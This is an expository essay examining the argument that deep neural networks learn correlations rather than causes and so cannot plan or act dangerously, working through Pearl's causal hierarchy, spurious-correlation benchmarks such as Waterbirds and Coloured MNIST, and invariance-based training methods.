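# Correlation and causation in deep neural networks, and the limits this places on planning and dangerous action

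## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Some networks recognise images or transcribe speech, while the large language models behind today's chatbots produce text. Developers also use networks as agents, systems that choose actions in an environment to achieve a goal, such as repairing software or controlling a robot.

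Much of this training aims at prediction, and a good predictor need not track causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. Critics of deep learning hold that the technique captures correlations and misses causes, and that a system with this defect cannot plan or act reliably outside simple settings. Some sceptics of AI risk go on to conclude that such systems are less dangerous than many people fear. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

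1. Developers train deep neural networks to predict: the label of an image, the next word of a text, the move a person made.
2. Training of this kind yields correlations, and layers of features built out of correlations. It does not yield causal models, meaning descriptions of what depends on what that also predict the results of interfering.
3. Planning in a complex world needs a causal model, because a plan is a forecast of what the planner's own actions will bring about.
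4. So deep networks cannot plan well in a complex world.
5. So they cannot act very dangerously there.

The last step depends on an unstated assumption that doing great harm requires good planning. The claim about causal models may mean either that the training data contain too little information to determine what causes what, or that no causal model ever forms inside the network. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Later sections test each step separately. If any step fails, so does the argument, though its conclusion could still be true for another reason.

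### How a deep network learns

*Deep Learning*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), uses the standard teaching example of a network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel as a number. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Units in each later layer do the same with the outputs of the layer before it. A deep network is one with many such layers. The final layer produces ten numbers, which serve as probabilities for the ten digits.

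At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Training needs a measure of how bad they are, and this measure is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the network gave the right digit a probability of 1, the loss is 0; at one half it is about 0.7, and at one in a hundred about 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss L would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

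w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. The procedure repeats this over batch after batch of examples. In the 2012 network that made the method famous, as Marcus recounts, it tuned 60 million weights on roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories.

Nobody has to specify which features of the picture matter. Units in the lower layers may learn to respond to horizontal lines, and units in higher layers to more complex shapes that combine them, because this helps to reduce the loss. A language model learns by the same method. Its input is a stretch of text, its output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the correct answer is the token that came next in the text.

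The loss also determines what a perfectly trained network would output. Suppose that some outcome Y follows a given input X in a fraction p of the recorded cases. If the network gives it the probability q, the average loss over those cases is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and this is smallest when q = p. So the ideal predictor outputs the conditional probability P(Y|X), the frequency of Y among the cases in which X appeared. More data or a bigger network brings the output closer to that number. But nothing in the formula depends on what would happen to Y if somebody changed X, and this is the mathematical core of the critics' complaint. It applies to the prediction stage of training. Developers usually add further stages, among them reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and the training procedure adjusts it according to the reward that follows, and "trained to predict" describes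 those stages less well.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

An example with made-up numbers shows how far P(Y|X) can lie from the effect of X. Let the sun shine on half of all days. In sunshine a person wears shorts with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.1. The same person buys an ice cream with probability 0.9 in sunshine and 0.25 otherwise, whatever he or she is wearing. Call the sun Z, the shorts X and the ice cream Y. Among 2,000 people, each on a different day, the expected counts are:

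| Weather | Clothes | People | Ice creams bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Shorts | 800 | 720 |
| Sun | Other | 200 | 180 |
| No sun | Shorts | 100 | 25 |
| No sun | Other | 900 | 225 |

Of the 900 people in shorts, 745 buy an ice cream, so P(Y|X=1) = 745/900 = 0.83. Of the 1,100 others, 405 do, so P(Y|X=0) = 405/1,100 = 0.37. The correlation is strong, and a network trained only on clothes and purchases would learn these two probabilities. They are the right ones for some purposes. For example, a vendor can use them to judge how much stock to bring out from how many passers-by are wearing shorts.

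Handing out free shorts will not help a vendor sell more ice cream. The sun is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other. Handing out shorts is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) writes this as do(X=1), to distinguish it from observing that X=1. Ordering all 2,000 people to wear shorts does not change the weather. The 1,000 people in the sun buy 900 ice creams and the 1,000 under cloud buy 250, for a total of 1,150, so P(Y|do(X=1)) = 0.575. Banning shorts gives the same total, so P(Y|do(X=0)) = 0.575 too. Wearing shorts therefore has no effect on ice cream sales, despite the gap of 46 percentage points in the records.

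A causal graph makes the reasoning general. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In this case one arrow runs from sun to shorts and another from sun to ice cream. An intervention on shorts deletes the arrow that leads into shorts and leaves the rest of the graph alone. In algebra, the observed frequency averages over the weather that goes with the clothes:

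P(Y|X=x) = Σz P(Y|X=x, Z=z) · P(Z=z|X=x)

whereas the effect of the intervention averages over the weather as it is:

P(Y|do(X=x)) = Σz P(Y|X=x, Z=z) · P(Z=z)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. Eight out of nine people seen in shorts are out in the sun, but only half of the people made to wear shorts are. Pearl gives the second formula, called the adjustment formula, as a way to calculate an effect from non-experimental records. It works when the records include the confounder and the graph is right, which the table alone can't establish. If the arrow between sun and shorts pointed the other way, so that putting on shorts brought out the sun, the same 2,000 records would imply P(Y|do(X=1)) = 0.83.

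Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which other writers often call the ladder of causation. The lowest level is association, or what one variable indicates about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second level is intervention, which includes questions such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles the price. Past sales data alone can't answer this, because earlier price rises happened for particular reasons, and customers may respond differently to this one. The third level is counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. An example is what Joe would earn now if he had finished college, given his actual earnings and the fact that he left after two years. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but information about associations alone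 does not determine the effects of interventions, and experimental results alone do not determine counterfactuals.

The ice cream example also shows the gap between experiments and counterfactuals. Suppose a researcher assigns clothes at random on cloudy days and finds that a quarter of the people wearing shorts buy ice cream, as do a quarter of those wearing trousers. Clothes might make no difference to anyone, or a quarter of the population could buy only when wearing shorts and a different quarter only when wearing trousers. The experiment gives the same result in both cases. But a customer who bought an ice cream while wearing shorts would also have bought one in trousers only in the first case. Determining which case is true requires a model of how each person's purchase comes about.

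### The critiques of 2018

Pearl's paper dates from January 2018, before the large language models, and Pearl has since changed his view, but it remains the clearest source for the claim that prediction does not yield causal models. He argued that machine learning worked almost entirely at the level of association, the lowest level, and that a cleverer training objective could not help. A system that optimises some property of the observed data and refers to nothing outside them stays at that level "regardless of how big the data." No learning machine then in operation, he wrote, could answer a question about an intervention it had not met before, such as what would follow from a ban on cigarettes. He concluded that human-level AI could not come from such learning alone and would need both data and explicit causal models. He took a precedent from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account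 of ancient astronomy, in which the Babylonians predicted the sky better than the Greeks did, but the Greeks, who had wild physical pictures of it, thought of measuring the size of the Earth.

The theorem behind this is sound, but it is narrower than the conclusion. It concerns what a person or machine can infer without causal assumptions from observational data (data recorded without anyone setting the variables on purpose), and it is not specific to neural networks. Pearl acknowledged that a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by trying the actions available to them. A network that learns from the results of its own actions therefore has information that a passive observer lacks. Experiments are needed to show whether it uses that information well.

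Marcus published his critique in the same month and listed ten limits of deep learning, one of them that it has "no inherent representation of causality." A network can easily learn that taller children know more words. It will less easily represent that age confounds the two, since children grow taller and learn more words as they get older. Another limit was that deep learning presumes a stable world, so it suits Go, whose rules never change, better than politics or economics. Marcus expected systems that predict share prices to fail eventually, as Google Flu Trends did. It estimated flu cases from web searches with great success at first, then missed the peak of the 2013 season.

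Most of Marcus's evidence concerned brittleness. Researchers at the company Vicarious took a network that had mastered the video game Breakout and moved the paddle to a different height, and the network failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. One of his own experiments, from 1997, shows how such failures arise. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied even numbers they had not seen, but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers all end in zero in binary, so always writing zero as the last digit gave the same answers in training as copying it.

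These results were real, but they support the causal claim only indirectly. A system can fail on altered inputs because it lacks a causal model or because it has seen too few examples, and none of the experiments was designed to separate the two. Deep learning has also improved since then. Marcus gave "can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" as an example of a question that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to tackle with deep learning, and any current chatbot can answer it. He did not want to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver, a good tool that needs to be used alongside others.

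Neither paper says much about why planning should need a causal model. A blog post from the same year, *Deep learning – deeper flaws?* (2018), summarised Pearl's reason in a sentence. Actions are interventions that override existing causes, so nobody can work out their effects from associations alone. The vendor's plan to give away shorts fails for this reason. He used a frequency observed among people who had dressed for the weather to predict what people would do in the shorts he gave them. The example shows only that acting on a confounded correlation goes wrong. It doesn't show how often an agent in a complex world meets such correlations, or how good a causal model it needs to plan adequately.

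### The argument since 2025

Writers now direct this critique at language models. *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (2025) calls agents built on language models "associational machines" and traces their errors to this, especially under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. In its example, an agent learns a sign of fraud in one financial market and keeps relying on it in another, where it no longer indicates fraud. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the critique to loss functions, arguing that lower prediction error does not imply any grasp of mechanism. A classifier may reach 99% accuracy on chest X-rays by reading the hospital's watermark, if the watermark happens to correlate with the diagnosis.

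*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists causal reasoning among the best-supported requirements for general intelligence, and argues that a system which models only statistical associations cannot reliably answer questions about interventions. It states Pearl's result that information from a lower level does not answer questions at a higher level "without additional causal assumptions." A system might acquire such assumptions, for instance from what people have written about causes, so the result leaves open whether it could answer higher-level questions.

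Other critics blame the design of language models and recommend world models instead, which are internal models that predict how the environment will change given the agent's actions. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) points out that a world model takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, so the action is a separate input, much as in P(Y|do(X)), while a language model learns from a fixed body of text. But the paper also concedes that a world model trained only on passive recordings may learn spurious correlations like any other network, and that causal reasoning depends on enough interventions during training. If so, the source of the data matters more than the design, and a language model whose training includes the results of its own actions is no longer a passive reader.

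### What experts have thought

Experts have never agreed on how serious the problem is. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 of them about the limits of deep learning as a way to build machines that match average adults on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant work. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. She chose them for the variety of their arguments, so the interviews show the reasons experts had but not how common each view was among experts. All 25 thought deep learning was useful, but together they named 40 limitations, some of which overlap.

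Cremer then identified five open questions that both optimists and pessimists used to support their positions. Two were whether networks form abstract concepts effectively and how encouraging their ability to generalise is. The other three belong to the argument about causes. Is it necessary and feasible to build compressed causal and explanatory models of the environment with deep learning? Will a sufficiently complex training environment be enough for long-term planning to emerge? Does deep learning require, and can it support, learning by intervening in a real and complex environment? Optimists thought that reasoning and planning might appear as networks and data grew, while pessimists expected that essential insights were still missing and that scale would not supply them. Some items on the list of 40 were soon out of date, such as a weak ability to build and parse grammatical sentences,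 which language models overcame within a few years. The three questions about causes, planning and intervention are harder to settle because fluent output is not enough to answer them.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, gives a larger but cruder measure of opinion. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Two thirds were mainly in academia, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). That may not be 76% of all 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer; a little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. Fortune (2025) reported the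 result alongside the opinion of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI.

The survey is weak support for the argument about causes. Its question was about scaling as a path to general intelligence, and a respondent could doubt that path for reasons unrelated to causation. The Decoder's summary of the report mentions gaps in causal reasoning, but it also lists trouble with long-term planning, the inability to keep learning after training, and the lack of a structured memory for past episodes. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents wanted to rely heavily on symbolic AI, an older kind that works with explicit rules and logic. Even a system well short of general intelligence could plan well enough to do damage.

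The AAAI report comes closer to the causal question in its chapter on embodied AI, the study of agents that have a body and act in a physical environment. The panel writes that passive agents, which only watch video or read text, "typically learn correlational models", whereas embodied agents can learn, test and revise causal ones. It adds that having a body is sufficient to learn causal models but not strictly necessary. The panel thus attributes the limit to passive learning and does not claim that it is inherent to neural networks.

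## How training on fixed data picks out predictive features

Fitting a network to a fixed collection of examples is a case of empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is the statistician's word for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average runs over the examples in hand, since nobody has all the cases that could ever arise. Given n inputs xᵢ with their correct answers yᵢ, training searches for the network f with the smallest

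R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The critics' claim that such training yields correlations and no causal model is, to begin with, a claim about what this formula rewards.

Empirical risk minimisation favours any feature of the input that lowers the average error on the training data, R(f), whether or not the feature's link with the answer will last. Because R(f) is an average, a network can do badly on a small part of the data if this lets it do better on the rest. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy example with two candidate predictors and data from several domains, meaning sets of conditions under which people collected the data. One predictor is wrong 30% of the time in every domain. The other is always right in half the domains and wrong half the time in the rest. Its average error is 25%, so empirical risk minimisation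 selects it, even though it does no better than chance in half the domains.

Gradient descent also favours features that are easy to learn. With the logarithmic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's score for an answer is q − y, where q is the probability the network gives that answer and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A simple feature brings q close to y early in training. The slope on those examples is then nearly zero, so they do little to make the network learn a harder feature that would give the same answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated an earlier demonstration using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. In training, both halves always matched the label, so the network could have used either, but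 it relied on the digit. When they mismatched the halves, the network got every image in the worst-affected group wrong.

### Birds, backgrounds and coloured digits

The best-known demonstration with more natural images is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combined photographs of birds with photographs of land and water, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, leaving 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. A rule that used only the background would therefore be right for 95% of the training pictures.

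The trained network was right on 97.3% of new pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but on only 60.0% in its worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from those 56 did not carry over to other waterbirds on land, which suggests that it memorised them. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training picture, accuracy in the worst group fell to 21.3%. They found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and fewer than 1% of the pictures showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, and accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%.

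*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a harsher test called Coloured MNIST. A network has to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label at most 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but only 10% of the test set. A network trained on both training sets together scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network trained and tested on the same digits in grey scored 73.0% in the test.

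The network failed on Waterbirds because it made too little use of the bird, which always determines the right answer. In Coloured MNIST, relying on colour was consistent with the training formula, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, at 85% on average against 75%. More data of the same kind would have reinforced that reliance.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues then tested what the Waterbirds network had learned about birds by replacing its last layer, which only forms weighted sums of the features from earlier layers. They kept the earlier layers unchanged and trained the new last layer on a small set of pictures in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. (Their version of plain training did better than the 2019 one.) On the celebrity photographs it rose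 from 46.9% to 88.3%, and on a task of spotting toxic comments from 55.6% to 70.1%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps classify pictures that resemble the training set.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues left out the exceptions, so that every waterbird in training was on water and every landbird on land. The network got 38.4% of ordinary test pictures right in the worst group. When the background was replaced with plain grey, it got 94% right, almost as many as a network trained only on birds against grey (95.5%). So it could recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them. They also found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

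This weakens the idea that training for prediction produces only shallow associations. The network had learned the stable feature, and its errors came mostly from the weight the last layer gave that feature. However, the network had already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, which probably taught it a good deal about birds, although the researchers got similar results on simpler images without this earlier training. Retraining the last layer could not fully recover the information about cars and trucks when the digit above them had always predicted the label in training. It also did little to make a network classify objects by shape when their surface texture suggested a different object. It raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while a network trained from scratch on images stripped of their natural texture reached 81%.

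The network depended on the balanced pictures for information about which feature to trust, and so on people who knew that the background was irrelevant. Balancing the backgrounds makes them independent of the bird, much as a researcher makes a treatment independent of other factors by assigning it at random. The 240 exceptions among the original 4,795 pictures provided a little of this information, but the version without exceptions provided none.

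### Large pretrained models

Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST are small datasets built to contain misleading cues, so results on them are weak evidence of how often a network trained on a large part of the web relies on such cues. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested, without further training, 194 public models that had learned to match pictures with captions, some from billions of examples. One test used the celebrity photographs. Another, UrbanCars, used pictures of city and country cars in which the background or a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may suggest the wrong type of car.

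Larger models were better at ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on the celebrity photographs and almost zero (0.05) on UrbanCars. Among models that shared their training data and design, the larger ones scored on average 2.6 points higher in ordinary recognition and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, though, and the larger model did better in about half the comparisons.

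The amount of training data mattered more, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars, and so did its quality. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Some of that gap may come from differences in model design, but comparisons that changed only the data showed the same pattern. Three models with nearly equal scores in ordinary recognition, between 83% and 85%, scored 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars. So reliance on background cues is common in these models but varies widely. The results don't transfer directly to the largest chatbots, because these models only match pictures to captions and none has more than 3.6 billion parameters.

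Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions in which a spurious cue suggests a wrong answer, and the best model then available got 37.9% of them right. Such models also report objects that are not in the picture, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces some of these errors to scenes in which the objects usually appear. Models can learn shortcuts in later stages of training too. During reinforcement learning, a network called a reward model scores another model's outputs. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models meant to judge text and images together had learned to judge by the text alone, which worked on data like the training set but failed on other data. A training method designed to discourage this shortcut raised average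 accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%.

A model may also score well on supposedly unfamiliar data only because it was trained on similar pictures. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that web-scale training sets often already contain sketches, cartoons and other material that older benchmarks use as unfamiliar data.

### Whether more varied data can cure the problem

If better data helped on UrbanCars, a large and varied enough training set might break every spurious correlation. AI safety researchers argued in 2022 that it could not, because some causes are missing from the data. The ice cream example shows how this works. Suppose that the records list clothes and purchases but not the weather. Add to the original town a second one where people dress and buy by the same habits, but the sun shines on only one day in ten instead of one in two. In either town, the chance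 that a person in shorts buys an ice cream is

P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9 · P(Z=1|X=1) + 0.25 · P(Z=0|X=1)

The climate enters through P(Z=1|X=1), the share of people in shorts who are out in the sun. In the sunny original town this is eight in nine, as before, and in the dull one it is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

so P(Y=1|X=1) falls from 0.83 to 0.56, although nobody's habits have changed.

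If a network is trained on equal numbers of records from both towns, with no labels for the town, it learns from the pooled frequency. Per thousand people, the sunny town supplies 450 in shorts, who buy 372.5 ice creams on average, and the dull town supplies 170, who buy 94.5. The pooled frequency is 467/620, or 0.75, which is wrong in both towns. More records from the same two towns only bring the network closer to 0.75. It would be right in a third town only if the training mixture happened to match that town's climate. With town labels, the network could learn 0.83 for one town and 0.56 for the other, but it still couldn't learn the figure for a town it had never seen. Putting people in shorts has no effect on sales in any climate, but nothing in the training formula pushes the network to learn this.

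The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nothing else in the records reveals the weather. Critics replied that a deep network can infer a hidden variable from its effects on other variables. Records that also mention sunscreen and umbrellas would reveal a lot about the sun. Clothes alone would help if there were enough records, since about 45 of every 100 people wear shorts in the sunny town and 17 of every 100 in the dull one. A network given a hundred records from one place before making its forecast could easily tell the two climates apart. The researchers answered that a network trained on fixed data can generate hypotheses about hidden variables but cannot determine which is right without labels or experiments. One critic had mentioned Gregor Mendel, who inferred hereditary factors that he could not see, and the researchers pointed out that Mendel had needed experiments to do it.

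A network can make good forecasts without observing a hidden cause if the context contains good enough clues to it. A large language model often has a great deal of context, but this doesn't help if the hidden cause leaves no trace there. Planning also requires knowing what causes what. A network may discover that some unnamed quantity goes with shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, and still be unable to tell from these records whether that quantity causes people to wear shorts or wearing shorts causes it.

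Some indirect evidence suggests that large networks pick up such context. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compared plain pooled training with a version that also used information about each image's domain, such as photograph, painting or sketch. The extra information helped in most settings, but hardly at all with the largest pretrained models. Perhaps these models could already recognise a picture's style, but their scores were also close to perfect, which left little room for improvement.

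Another reply appealed to compression. A network fitting more and more data with a limited number of weights should prefer compact explanations to a separate shortcut for every situation. On this view, spurious patterns drop out as training grows and the true causal structure remains. Other commenters expected a network to learn the causal structure and keep the spurious patterns as well, since both lower the loss, and the example supports them. When the records omit the weather, knowing a person's clothes saves about 0.16 bits per record in describing who buys ice cream. Over a million records that is about 160,000 bits, far more than it takes to store the pattern, so an ideal compressor would keep it. If the records include the weather, clothes add nothing and the compressor can drop them. Compression therefore helps only where the network can already see or infer the missing cause, and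 the first reply already covers that case. The results of the study by Sarridis and colleagues fit this conclusion better than the hope that scale removes shortcuts, since greater size alone did not make the models more reliable on UrbanCars.

Some critics proposed that the network keep training wherever people use it. In the dull town, this would move its estimate to 0.56, the correct forecast there. But the researchers replied that the network would only have replaced the old town's correlation with the new town's. A vendor who took 0.56 as the effect of handing out shorts would still be mistaking a correlation for an effect.

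The data-diversity argument therefore rules out a guarantee but still allows large improvements. In experiments with synthetic data, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) made the training environments differ increasingly in how strongly the spurious features correlated with the answer. As these differences grew, the worst-group accuracy of plain training rose from 54% to 76%.

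### Training for features that stay stable

If pooling hides the differences between towns, one remedy is to keep the datasets separate and use those differences. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between green and the label "cow" is strong in both countries but varies in strength, whereas the link between a cow's shape and the label is equally strong everywhere. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, aims to keep only features whose link to the label is stable across datasets.

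A small linear example of theirs shows the connection with causes. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of Y:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10 these are 0.09 and 0.91, and with σ² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. Plain training therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y, and its weights change with the environment. The best prediction from X₁ alone, the cause of Y, gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the rule based on X₁ alone still works, but the rules that use X₂ give absurd answers.

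For deep networks the method splits the network into a part Φ that computes features and a final classifier w on top. It minimises the total risk, Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), over the training environments e, on condition that the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in each of them. That condition is expensive to check, so in practice the researchers minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

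Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If changing w slightly would reduce the loss in some environment, the output does not suit that environment and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy. On Coloured MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues used this method to raise test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, not far below the limit of 75%.

A related method, risk extrapolation, penalises differences in the loss itself. Its most common version, V-REx, minimises

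Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(Rₑ(f))

where β plays the part of λ and the variance runs across environments. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe it as the more stable of the two in practice.

Enthusiasm for invariant risk minimisation soon faded after careful comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed it, tested it against plain training and seven other methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reports that average accuracy on unfamiliar domains was 67.0% for plain training, 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 67.2% for the best method. No method beat plain training by more than a point on average under any of the three ways they used to choose settings.

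Their results on Coloured MNIST show one reason. Researchers usually choose λ by holding back part of the training data and keeping the setting that does best on it. Colour predicts well in that held-back data too, so this procedure favours networks that use colour. With settings chosen this way, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%, averaged across the choices of test environment. When the researchers chose settings by looking at test data, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. So the method can work, but its users had no way to find the right setting without data from the new conditions.

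In most of the other datasets, the domains differ in style, for instance photographs against cartoons, while the relation between what a picture shows and its label stays the same. Plain training therefore has no systematic reason to fail, and invariance methods have less to correct. These methods also need training environments that differ in the right ways. Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee only for linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the model. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* found invariance methods most brittle when both the variety of environments and the number of examples were small. No amount of tuning would help in the two-town example, because the records contain nothing stable for the methods to keep. The frequency of purchases among people in shorts differs between the towns, and so does the overall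 frequency (0.575 against 0.315).

The penalties can also select the wrong feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical formula fails on some variants of Coloured MNIST, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and the digit is not. In the linear example, predicting Y from its cause X₁ gives an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while predicting it from its effect X₂ gives 1 in both. V-REx rewards equal losses, so it favours X₂. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, analyses the general case and shows that methods of this type recover the causal predictor if the noise in Y stays the same across environments. They select the effect if only the noise in Y changes, and no predictor meets their criterion if the noise in X₂ changes as well.

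Later tests have had mixed results. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) compared V-REx with plain training on coloured digits. It measured how often a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Under altered conditions, plain training scored 0.217 and V-REx scored 0.545. V-REx stopped the colour from misleading the network, but the network learned little else that helped it rank the examples. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study in which invariant risk minimisation improved little on plain training at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

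The most recent large comparison covers networks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and compared plain training with eight specialised methods. They did not test invariant risk minimisation or V-REx, so their results bear only on the wider effort to beat plain training. They found that no method won consistently, and they call the gains marginal. That description is fair for recognising sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%, but it understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults, where the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. A network trained directly on data from the new conditions reached 99.9% on the motor task, so most of the gap between plain training and that score remained.

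*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the idea behind these methods. It argues that invariance is a better basis than probability for learning what is true, because a probability belongs to a single distribution, while invariance is a property across distributions. But it is hard to know which variations to collect. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies invariant risk minimisation to text and creates its environments by varying the strength of the spurious correlations, which requires already knowing what they are. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that every such method, including plain training, assumes some kind of stability between the training data and the conditions of use, and that the training data cannot show whether this assumption is true.

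## What observation cannot settle, and what text adds

A network trained on the pooled records of the two towns can forecast ice cream sales and still be wrong about the effect of handing out shorts. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that, for almost all causal models, observational data alone cannot determine the effects of interventions. This result, the causal hierarchy theorem, makes precise the critics' claim that training data contain too little information to determine what causes what.

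### Two models behind the same records

The theorem concerns structural causal models. Such a model has observed variables, unobserved background variables with their probabilities, and a rule for each observed variable that computes its value from the background variables and some of the other observed ones. With the rules unchanged, the model generates the data that a passive observer would record. To find the effect of do(X=x), we replace the rule for X with the constant x, keep the other rules and run the model again.

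Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every such model, there is another that generates the same observational data but predicts a different result for some intervention. Likewise, for almost every model, there is another that makes the same predictions for all interventions but a different one for some counterfactual. "Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception, though the first result holds for every model.

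A small example shows why. Two neighbours, Ann and Ben, each have a porch light, and someone across the street notes every evening which lights are on. Both are on in 40% of evenings and both are off in 40%. Only Ann's is on in 10%, and only Ben's in the remaining 10%. Two models could explain this:

- Ann tosses a coin to decide. Ben copies her with probability 0.8 and otherwise does the opposite.
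- Ben tosses a coin to decide. Ann copies him with probability 0.8 and otherwise does the opposite.

Call Ann's light X and Ben's Y. Under either model, P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and P(X=1, Y=0) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the other two figures match as well. Now suppose that a visitor switches Ann's light on:

If Ben copies Ann, P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.8

If Ann copies Ben, P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5

More notes would not show the observer which number is right, because both models predict the same notes. A hidden common cause would also fit. If a message went out each evening telling the whole street "on" or "off" at random, and each neighbour obeyed it with probability 0.887, the notes would look the same even though neither light affects the other. The general proof uses the same construction, in which a single hidden variable that drives all the observed ones can reproduce any correlation without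 any observed variable affecting another.

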